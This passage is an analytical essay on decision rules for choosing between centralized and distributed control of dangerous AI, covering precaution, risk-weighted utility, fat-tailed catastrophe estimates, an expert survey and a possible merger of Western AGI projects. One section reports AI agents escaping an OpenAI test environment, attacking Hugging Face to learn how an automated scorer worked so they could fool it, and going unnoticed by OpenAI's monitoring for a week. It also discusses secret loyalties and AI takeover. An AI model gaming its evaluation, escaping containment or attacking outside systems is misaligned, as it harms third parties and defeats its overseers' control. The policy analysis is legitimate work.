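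This is the best defense of a precautionary rule because it turns the contradiction Sunstein found into a test the rule has to pass. Accepting it also means dropping the crop paper's most distinctive claim, that the mere possibility of ruin is enough to decide the question.

### Precaution against AI

Lawyers have begun to apply the precautionary principle to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, discusses applying the principle to threats whose existence scientists dispute. It cites opponents, including John McGinnis, who has called regulating against AI's existential threat a "folly", and Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, who listed ten ways the principle undermines progress in AI.

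Taleb and colleagues would answer such disputes by saying that doubt is a reason for more caution. If we trust our models less, we should consider a wider range of outcomes possible, including worse ones. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks expert disagreement makes a danger safe to ignore. But it doesn't show whether central control or distributed defense is safer, because we are also unsure how a central body would behave.

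The ruin argument can also be made against spreading dangerous AI. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and nobody can recall every copy, much as nobody can recall modified genes that have passed into wild plants. If such a model could help someone cause a global disaster, the developer would have to prove before release that it was safe, and could hardly do so with near-certainty.

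The argument works equally well against central control. A central body could fail for everyone at once, and its founders could not prove with near-certainty that it would never leak a model or turn against the public. So the principle forbids both central control and distributed defense, even though this is the kind of case Taleb and colleagues designed it for. Placing the burden of proof on whoever wants change doesn't help choose between them, because that protects the existing situation, in which several companies are racing to build more capable systems, and nobody has proved that safe either.

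The paper's practical advice is more useful than its prohibition. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that stop harm from spreading, and they prefer removing a source of danger to adding a safeguard, which may have unexpected effects. On this view, Miotti's ban on superintelligence is better than the international facility he helped propose in 2023, because a ban creates no facility that could fail. But a body with enough power over the world's computing to enforce the ban could itself become dangerous.

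Taleb and colleagues also recommend dividing exposure equally among many unrelated sources of risk. An investor who divides money equally among n funds, for example, loses only 1/n of it if one fund collapses. This model fits defenders who use different software and each protect a small part of the whole, but it doesn't fit developers of dangerous AI, because one developer's mistake might destroy everything and each added developer adds a chance of ruin. When the sources of risk are connected, they say, people should reduce their total exposure, which here would mean building fewer dangerous systems.

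Finally, the paper links top-down design with fat tails, in which a single extreme event can outweigh all the others, and bottom-up tinkering with thin tails, in which no single event matters much. If this held for AI, it would be a strong argument for distributed defense. But in the paper's own examples, how far harm can spread matters more than whether something was designed. Taleb and colleagues exempt nuclear reactors, which engineers design from the top down, because an accident stays local. They list pandemics among the fat-tailed disasters because travel carries disease around the world, even though nobody designs most pandemics.

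How easily harm can spread matters more than who made the plan. In the ruin argument, bottom-up change is safe because a bad variant stays rare and dies out before it gets far. But an amateur's modification of an AI model can reach thousands of computers in a day, and criminals will copy it further if they find it useful. A distributed world in which everyone builds on the same two or three models would also be a monoculture, however many people modified them. Distributed defense has thin tails only if its defenders are different and separate enough that one failure stays local. A central project could get some of that protection by dividing its systems into parts that can't all fail together, but the same people would still be in charge of every part.

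## Extinction, permanent tyranny and aversion to risk

If both central control and distributed defense could end in ruin, one could prefer whichever is less likely to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general version of this rule, called maxipok, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under maxipok, people should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls a catastrophe existential if it ends intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even if billions of people lived under it.

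### When the future outweighs everything else

Maxipok follows from expected value if the future is worth vastly more than the present, just as expected harm and the probability of ruin agreed in the worked comparison when the loss from ruin was large enough. Suppose the future is worth a million times as much as everything that exists today. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is then worth 100 times everything that exists today, which is more than any benefit to people now alive. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *Existential risk*, the conclusion is that a utilitarian can replace the goal of maximizing expected total utility with "Minimize existential risk!"

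Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and its weakness is that it treats all OK outcomes alike. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the average future without one is worth 10% of the best possible future. A policy that raises the chance to 91% brings the expected value to 9.1% of the best. A policy that instead doubles the value of the average future without catastrophe brings it to 18%, but the first policy ranks higher under maxipok because only it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

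*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes four possible futures to show how much the quality of the future could vary. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life, and Pettigrew chose all the numbers for illustration.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
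| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The most likely future in this model is worth only a hundred-millionth of the best one. A defender of maxipok could reply that such a future is an existential catastrophe because it wastes nearly all of humanity's potential. The probability of an OK outcome would then be 1 in 100,000, compared with 99% if the mediocre future counts as OK, so it depends almost entirely on how one defines OK. A better reply is that people who survive with their freedom intact could improve a mediocre future later. That may be true, but then the freedom to correct mistakes matters as much as survival.

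Maxipok also treats extinction and permanent tyranny as equally bad. Someone who thinks one is much worse than the other needs a rule that distinguishes between them, and someone averse to risk may want to give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

A catastrophe-averse person gives large death tolls more than proportional weight. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes a different kind of caution, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes of the same choice. With the utilities in order from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ,

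Risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting u₃ or better, and so on. A person is sure of at least the worst outcome, and each further term adds the gain from doing one step better. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a gain with a 50% probability gets a weight of only 25%, so the person is cautious.

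In Buchak's example, a student can go to law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, or to music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 either way. Music has the higher expected utility, 1 versus 0.99. But if the probabilities of success are squared, using r(p) = p², law scores 0.98 and music 0.1. Squaring gives each option the average value of the worse of two independent attempts, and two attempts at a music career would both succeed only 1% of the time.

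Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ, within limits, over how to balance prudence, which means making sure bad outcomes aren't too bad, against the chance of something very good. It would be too cautious to choose a career in law over one in music if music had a 98% chance of success. Attitudes to risk matter most when the stakes are large and nobody can repeat the gamble. A civilization's choice about who should hold dangerous AI probably meets both conditions.

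### Why a cautious person might prefer extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to ensure a long and good future. He imagines two charities. One lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other works toward a peaceful, painless end to humanity, which raises the chance by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. By expected value, the first charity is much better, since it adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years of life.

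The ranking reverses if r(p) is p raised to a power above 1.5. Even at 1.5, the weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although the happy one is a hundred times as likely. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so by this measure it does more harm than good. This level of caution isn't extreme, since a person with a power of 1.5 would value an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35 units.

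Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as proof that something is wrong with the longtermist's ethics, and he says he doesn't know what to conclude.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give the best answer in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. Someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and poverty. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a good or middling future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely.

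One could object that tyranny may always return, while extinction is final. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that humanity is very unlikely to die out voluntarily. Realistic attempts to end it would involve means such as nuclear war, biological weapons or uncontrolled AI, any of which might leave survivors in a worse world. Trying to cause extinction could therefore make the miserable future more likely. This reply is convincing because Pettigrew's argument depends on a charity that can offer a painless end, and nobody knows how such a charity could work.

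The argument is also sensitive to numbers that nobody can estimate. Pettigrew's result held when he tried other probabilities of extinction, including one in six. But if the long miserable future has a chance of 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, and everything else stays the same, preventing extinction is better even with r(p) = p², because the gain from replacing extinction with a mediocre future outweighs the added risk of misery. Pettigrew also found that if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, a person with a power of 1.5 would again want to prevent extinction. With a power of 1.6, even eight times the value would not be enough.

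Buchak's theory has an odd consequence of its own. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider a gamble with a 70% chance of +100 and a 30% chance of −100. With r(p) = p², it scores −2, so a cautious person would prefer a certain 0. An even chance of replacing the gamble with that certain 0 should be an improvement, yet it scores −15.5, because the new middle outcome takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a serious reason to reject the theory. This consequence should at least worry anyone who wants to use the theory for AI policy, where the main reason for a precaution is often the chance to stop a disaster later.

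### How bad is permanent tyranny?

The same weighting can change the choice between central control and distributed defense. In an example with invented numbers, central control has an 80% chance of leading to a good future and a 20% chance of leading to permanent tyranny, because its leaders might turn its systems on everyone else. Distributed defense has a 58% chance of leading to a good future and a 42% chance of leading to extinction. A good future scores +100, extinction 0 and tyranny −100.

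Central control has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and distributed defense has an expected value of 58. With r(p) = p², central control scores −100 + 0.64 × 200 = 28, and distributed defense scores 0.3364 × 100, or about 33.6. Expected value narrowly favors central control, but a cautious person would choose distributed defense.

The result depends heavily on the score for tyranny. Distributed defense never leads to tyranny in this example, so its expected value stays at 58 and its risk-weighted value at 33.6 in every row of the table.

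| Score for permanent tyranny | Expected value of central control | Risk-weighted value of central control | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −120 | 56 | 20.8 | Distributed defense on both |
| −100 | 60 | 28 | Central control on expected value, distributed defense on risk-weighted value |
| −50 | 70 | 46 | Central control on both |
| 0 | 80 | 64 | Central control on both |

Caution changes the choice only if tyranny scores between about −84 and −110. Central control is better on both measures above that range, and distributed defense is better on both below it. If tyranny is no worse than extinction, no amount of caution makes distributed defense the better choice, because central control has a better chance of a good future and its bad outcome is at least as good. Under maxipok, central control is better in every row, by 80% to 58%, because tyranny and extinction count as the same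 failure.

Whether risk aversion supports central control or distributed defense therefore depends on which outcome one considers worst. People who use Buchak's theory make different assumptions about this. Pettigrew treats extinction as a way to avoid the worst outcome, whereas Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* counts the loss of the future in an existential catastrophe among the bad outcomes that a cautious person wants to avoid.

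The example also assumes that distributed defense can never end in tyranny, although Buterin himself warned of a protector who never gives up power. If 3 of the 42 percentage points assigned to extinction were instead assigned to tyranny, the worst outcome, the risk-weighted value of distributed defense would fall from 33.6 to 27.7. That is just below central control's 28, so distributed defense would lose the advantage that caution gave it.

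This form of caution has less effect in the original worked comparison, which has only one kind of ruin. Squaring the probabilities raises the weight of a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything to just under 2 in 1,000, so central control's yearly loss counts as 0.2 units instead of 0.1. Distributed defense's loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.59, because the worse of two years has about 12 incidents on average, and is still almost three times as large as central control's. Squaring the probabilities can at most double the weight of a rare disaster, so it doesn't reverse the ranking as squaring the size of the loss did.

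### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

A government choosing between these arrangements would be choosing for everyone, including people not yet born. Buchak's rule is to use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise to assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". Nobody can then reasonably complain that we took too great a risk on their behalf. We don't know the attitudes of future people, so Buchak concludes that we should be very cautious in decisions that mainly affect them. In climate policy, this means accepting large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster.

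According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution at caring roughly five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. Squaring probabilities gives a ratio of three to one, well within that limit.

Pettigrew thinks the rule is too strict, because even a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would refuse a risk could decide the matter. He would combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give cautious people extra weight. He imagines eight climbers on one rope whose leader can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. Three would want to turn back, and he thinks the leader should do so. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people would share this intuition, but they think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains it better. Such a duty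 would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. Consent doesn't help much with AI, though, since future people can't agree to either arrangement.

Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk should mean judging how good a gamble is for each person by that person's own standards. This is impossible for someone who would exist in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. Any choice that affects the chance of extinction also affects who will exist, so the principle gives little guidance about the people Buchak most wanted to protect.

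A choice can also change which attitudes people will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a parent who could have a child early, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The early child would grow up cautious and favor the later birth, while the later child would grow up bold and favor the earlier one. Whatever the parent does, the other choice was right under the rule. People raised under central control would probably also have different attitudes to risk from people raised under distributed defense, and neither group could settle for the other which policy was right.

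A government could avoid these difficulties by adopting the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. If r(p) is still a power of p, the exponent would be about 2.6. In the invented example, distributed defense would then be better if permanent tyranny scored below about −72, compared with −84 when r(p) is p squared. People could easily disagree by much more than these 12 points about how bad life under a permanent tyranny would be.

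## Estimating rare disasters in climate economics and AI

The worked comparison assumes a yearly chance of ruin of 1 in 1,000 under central control and 1 in 5,000 from a common-cause failure under distributed defense. These numbers are invented, and anyone applying the yardsticks to a real policy would have to replace them with estimates for events that have never happened. Climate economists have argued about a similar problem since 2009, when Martin Weitzman published what he called a "dismal theorem". It shows that when people know too little about the worst outcomes, their estimate of expected harm can be almost any size, depending on assumptions they can't check.

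### How missing knowledge fattens the tail

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers how much people will be able to consume about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. Suppose the logarithm of that amount follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, they can practically ignore the extremes, because an outcome ten standard deviations below the average has a chance of about 1 in 10²³.

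In reality, they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which may have been unusually calm. So they consider every possible width and weight each one by how well it fits the data. The result is Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same as the normal curve in the middle but has a fat tail. With ten observations and a standard starting assumption about the width, an outcome ten observed standard deviations below the average has a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the curve normal.

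Weitzman combines this tail with a standard utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. With risk aversion set to 2, a common choice, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much. Far out in the tail from those ten observations, twenty tenfold falls are only about a thousand times less likely than ten, but an extra unit is worth 10²⁰ times as much after twenty as after ten. The value keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks, so the average value over all outcomes is infinite. People would then give up almost everything today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman derives this infinity from ignorance about the tail, whereas Taleb and colleagues assumed that ruin is infinitely harmful.

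Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor, a level of consumption below which people die. To find it, he uses the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1%, and the extra unit is worth a million times as much. Weitzman thinks the value of a whole civilization must be much higher than that of one life, but he doesn't claim to know it. His floor serves the same purpose as L, the total loss from ruin in the worked comparison, and is just as hard to estimate.

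### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and developed the argument in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, whereas real societies accept tiny chances of extinction when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

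Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite result. In his simplified version, the chance of a very low level of consumption falls as a power of that level. The exponent measures how quickly it falls, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit is infinite only if

Risk aversion ≥ exponent + 1

To estimate the exponent, he collected data on economic output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at declines over ten-year periods. The exponent was 4.2 for declines of more than about 15% and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%, though the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe.

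These data are a weak guide to ruin because Liberia could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them, while a civilization that lost everything could not. Nordhaus's version also assumes a thinner tail than Weitzman's, because Nordhaus applies the power law to consumption itself and Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of consumption.

The two also disagree about the climate evidence. Weitzman drew on 22 studies and allowed for further feedbacks. He assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He arrived at them partly by averaging the studies' upper limits. Nordhaus considers this a mistake because an imprecise study raises the average even when better studies have narrowed the range. One of the 22 had no upper limit,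 so Weitzman had to substitute a figure. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that warming per doubling can't exceed about 12°C. He cites Christopher Costello and colleagues, who showed that a limit of this kind rules out the infinite result.

Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details (Weitzman 2011). Antony Millner later proposed a way of measuring welfare that gives catastrophes less influence over the total. Nordhaus thought economists should keep watching for extreme events, and his examples ranged from financial crises to "robotic enslavement". Nordhaus was right that the infinity depends on special assumptions, but Weitzman's main concern remains, because a finite estimate can still depend mostly on where somebody decided to cut off the tail.

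To check for this, Nordhaus suggests that a planner writing building rules for earthquakes could start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% annual chance, then add rarer ones and see whether the best rule keeps changing. In the worked comparison, a planner who ignored everything rarer than 1 in 100 a year would see no losses under central control and no chance of ruin under either arrangement. Central control would then be better by expected harm and variance, and the two would tie on probability of ruin. Once the planner included events with a 1 in 1,000 chance, distributed defense would be better by variance and probability of ruin.

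### How much the worst events count

The Pareto distribution, the usual model of a fat tail, shows how much an estimate can depend on a few events. If m is the smallest possible loss and a is the exponent, then

Chance of a loss above x = (m ÷ x)ᵃ

Suppose the smallest loss is 1. With an exponent of 2, one loss in 100 is above 10. These worst 1% average 20, so they contribute 0.2 of the overall average of 2, or 10%. With an exponent of 1.1, one loss in 100 is above 66, and the worst 1% average about 720. They contribute 7.2 of the overall average of 11, or about two-thirds. Someone who observes 50 such losses has a 60% chance of seeing none of the worst 1%, and would then typically estimate the average at about 3.8 instead of 11. The variance is even harder to estimate, because with an exponent of 2 or less it is infinite unless something caps the losses.

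In the worked comparison, every incident under distributed defense causes exactly 0.05 units of harm. If harm per incident instead followed a Pareto distribution with the same average, capped at 100 units, expected harm would stay at 0.5 units a year. An incident would destroy everything about once in 1.6 million years with an exponent of 2, but about once in 3,700 years with an exponent of 1.1. The latter is more frequent than the common-cause failure, which has a 1 in 5,000 chance a year. A fat tail can therefore create a risk of ruin under distributed defense even if no separate event defeats all the defenders.

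Counting incidents would help, but not enough to show which approach has the lower chance of ruin. After ten years and 100 incidents, an analyst who estimated the exponent at 1.1 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The yearly chance of ruin could then be anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 25,000, a range that includes central control's 1 in 1,000. Even this range assumes that the same curve holds from the smallest incident to the loss of everything, which data on small incidents can't confirm.

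### What a clean record can rule out

The same 100 incidents would give a good estimate of how often ordinary failures happen, about 8 to 12 a year. Total failures are harder to estimate because the record contains none. Ten years without a total failure rule out only a yearly chance above 26%, at 95% confidence, because even at 26% a year there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years.

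Many years without ruin also do little to settle a disagreement about how likely ruin is. Suppose an observer thinks the yearly chance of ruin is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000. After a century without ruin, the observer should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 48%.

Researchers can sometimes make up for a short record by combining many similar cases. Ten similar projects that each ran for ten years without a total failure would rule out a yearly chance above 3% per project. Central control makes this impossible by design, because it leaves only one project to observe, or at most a few.

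### Asking 272 experts

When there are no records, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, a public form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

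The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts gave detailed ratings only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts also rated who was most vulnerable and who was most responsible for prevention.

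Experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from 24 risks in two futures, one in which governments and companies continued as before and one in which they also took practical, cost-effective precautions. Without new precautions, 18 of the risks had an average probability of catastrophe above 10%. With them, all 24 were above 5%, and five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

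| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | 95% interval for the average | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks are the main danger when many people hold AI capabilities, and power centralization is the main danger when few do. The experts rated the two dangers almost equally, and the intervals overlap so much that the survey can't show which is more likely. The experts were also rating the world as it is, with neither central control nor distributed defense fully in place.

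Most of the catastrophes in the survey would fall far short of ruin. If the 100 units in the worked comparison are worth $100 trillion, a loss of $100 billion is 0.1 units, the same as two ordinary incidents. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000. If the 18 risks were independent, they would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities this way because the risks are probably correlated.

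Saeri and colleagues also found that experts mostly agreed on the typical level of harm but differed widely on the probability of catastrophe, especially for dangers with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralization. The intervals in the table measure uncertainty about the average answer, so they don't show how far apart individual experts were.

People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although some defined catastrophe by a far higher death toll, such as 800 million. In one tournament, forecasters gave human extinction from AI a chance of roughly 3% this century. Spread evenly, that is about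 1 in 2,500 a year, which lies between the two invented chances in the worked comparison. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", reject such probabilities altogether.

The survey is therefore useful evidence that many specialists expect serious harm and think precautions would reduce it, but it can't be used to estimate p and q, the yearly chances of ruin under central control and distributed defense.

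### A bounded failure in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

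OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to examine the period from 7 to 13 July, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators found about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers to the test, but they expected the automated scorer to detect the cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

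The incident is direct evidence that AI agents can fail together. Many of the 1,200 agents ran on the same models, and once some had found a way to cheat, others learned it from the message board. An analyst who had treated each agent as a separate small risk would have badly underestimated the chance that hundreds would act together. A common-cause failure could begin the same way among defenders who all rely on one model.

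It is less clear why the damage stayed small. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded within days, which counts in favor of distributed defense. But the agents were looking for information about a scorer, and attackers with the same access and a more destructive goal might have done much more harm. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that the next similar incident would also do little damage.

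OpenAI's monitoring did much worse. Forlini reports that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. If one body had controlled all the relevant systems, there might have been no outside company to notice the attack. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep the most sensitive systems of their international facility off the internet to prevent such an escape, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment meant to contain them.

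Safety guardrails on leading AI models also blocked some of Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then turned to GLM, a model with openly available weights. A central body that limited access to dangerous capabilities would need a way to give defenders access quickly.

The incident makes one route to a common-cause failure more credible, because researchers now have a real example of how hundreds of agents might start working together. But none of this gives a probability of ruin, since one incident can't establish how fat the tail is and nobody knows how many similar failures went undetected.

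### What each yardstick needs

| Yardstick | Inputs | What incident records can supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Frequency and average size of incidents, yearly chance of ruin, cost of ruin | Frequency, and average size if the tail is thin | Chance and cost of ruin |
| Variance | Frequency and average squared size of incidents, yearly chance of ruin, cost of ruin | Frequency, and average squared size if the tail is very thin | Chance and cost of ruin |
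| Probability of ruin | Chance of ruin in every year of the period | Evidence about how a total failure might begin | Chance of ruin |

Probability of ruin needs the fewest inputs, but it leaves out everything that people can measure well. An average yearly chance is also not enough to calculate it over a longer period. Suppose a central body has a 99% chance of being perfectly safe and a 1% chance of having a design flaw that creates a 10% chance of ruin every year. The average chance of ruin in the first year is 1 in 1,000, so expected harm that year is 0.1 units, the same as in the worked comparison. But the probability of ruin within a century is only about 1%, compared with 9.5% if the chance is known to be 1 in 1,000 every year. The long-run risk depends on whether the danger comes from ordinary bad luck each year or from a design flaw that may not exist.

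Ranking the two arrangements by probability of ruin is easier than estimating those probabilities. If the yearly chances are constant, one only needs to know which is larger, and studying how each arrangement could fail might show that without an estimate of either. Comparing expected harm also requires the size of the gap between the chances, because the harm from ruin at which the two arrangements break even depends on it. With 0.5 units of routine damage a year, that harm is 500 units if the gap is 1 in 1,000 but 50,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. No existing record or survey could distinguish those two gaps.

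## One Western AGI project or several

The United States may have to choose between central control and something looser before anyone can estimate the chance of ruin under either. That choice could be whether to merge the country's AGI projects into one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson studied this idea in their 2024 Forethought note and tentatively concluded against it. They define centralizing as merging all Western projects or shutting down all but the leader, and they assume that every Western project that matters is effectively American. A government could license several developers or inspect their training runs without centralizing in this sense. Keeping a handful of companies separate is only a step toward distributed defense, because they are still a very small group.

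### What a merger would change

Companies racing to build AGI have a reason to neglect safety. A merger would end that race within the United States, though teams inside the merged project might still race one another. Hadshar and Davidson think the safety gain could be modest, because regulation can restrain competing companies and competition also improves safety in some ways. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

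The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous and still stay ahead. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold back the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A merged project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, a pause would be politically harder.

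Readers of Forethought's note disagreed about whether a slower project would be bad. One thought the delay was the most important argument for merging, because it would leave more time for safety research. Another cited nuclear fusion as a warning, saying that supporters of one reactor design won most of the government money for about half a century and researchers neglected designs that might have worked better. Others replied that inadequate magnets and materials had held fusion back.

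The clearest effect of a merger is to concentrate power. When several companies compete, experts at one can recognize and expose wrongdoing at another, and each has to sell its best systems to keep up. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president has limited attention to divide among projects. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developers or a small group around them. Such a group could use the systems in a coup, and after a merger fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice beforehand.

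A merged project could have safeguards. For example, private companies might adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law might forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than competition, because the people in charge could later drop them. When projects compete, a company that stops selling its best products loses customers to its rivals.

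A merger could make security better or worse. A single project has fewer systems to protect, and more money and government help to protect them. But some weak points increase with the number of staff and buildings, and a national project might employ 1,000 people where three laboratories had employed 100 each. A merger would also signal that the United States was making an all-out effort, which could prompt China to try harder and earlier to steal the model weights. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to help more against less capable thieves than against China.

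### A verdict by expected harm

"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" concludes most firmly that nobody should be confident whether merging the projects would be good or bad. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because a permanent dictatorship could deprive humanity of much of the value of the future and the benefits of merging look small. It suggests that China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up, and that the US government could protect several projects or require them to protect themselves.

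Hadshar and Davidson implicitly use expected harm as their yardstick. In their note for Forethought, they say they could be wrong if the "probability-weighted impacts" of AI takeover, or of the spread of world-ending technologies, outweigh those of concentrated power. They don't put numbers on this comparison. The only figure they give is a chance of under 10% that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, leads to doom, and they note that many others put it higher.

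Their verdict would also change if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation failed to restrain the companies, or if China lacked the chips to respond. They think how well a government designs either arrangement matters more than how many projects there are. For instance, it could limit a central project to training basic models and testing their safety, and leave everything else to private companies. Or it could require separate projects to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. But either arrangement would need a competent government to work well, so a country that couldn't regulate five companies well would probably run a single project badly too.

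Some people favor planning for a merger because they think rising training costs will force one anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a second project can pay for itself if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, since half the revenue would still cover the cost.

### Theft and capture

More projects give thieves more targets, but they also make it harder for one group to seize everything. To illustrate the first effect with invented numbers, suppose each of five projects has a 2% chance a year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep their weights is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so thieves succeed at least once in 9.6% of years. A single project would be safer from theft if its own annual risk were below 9.6%, which is more than four times the risk at any one of the five.

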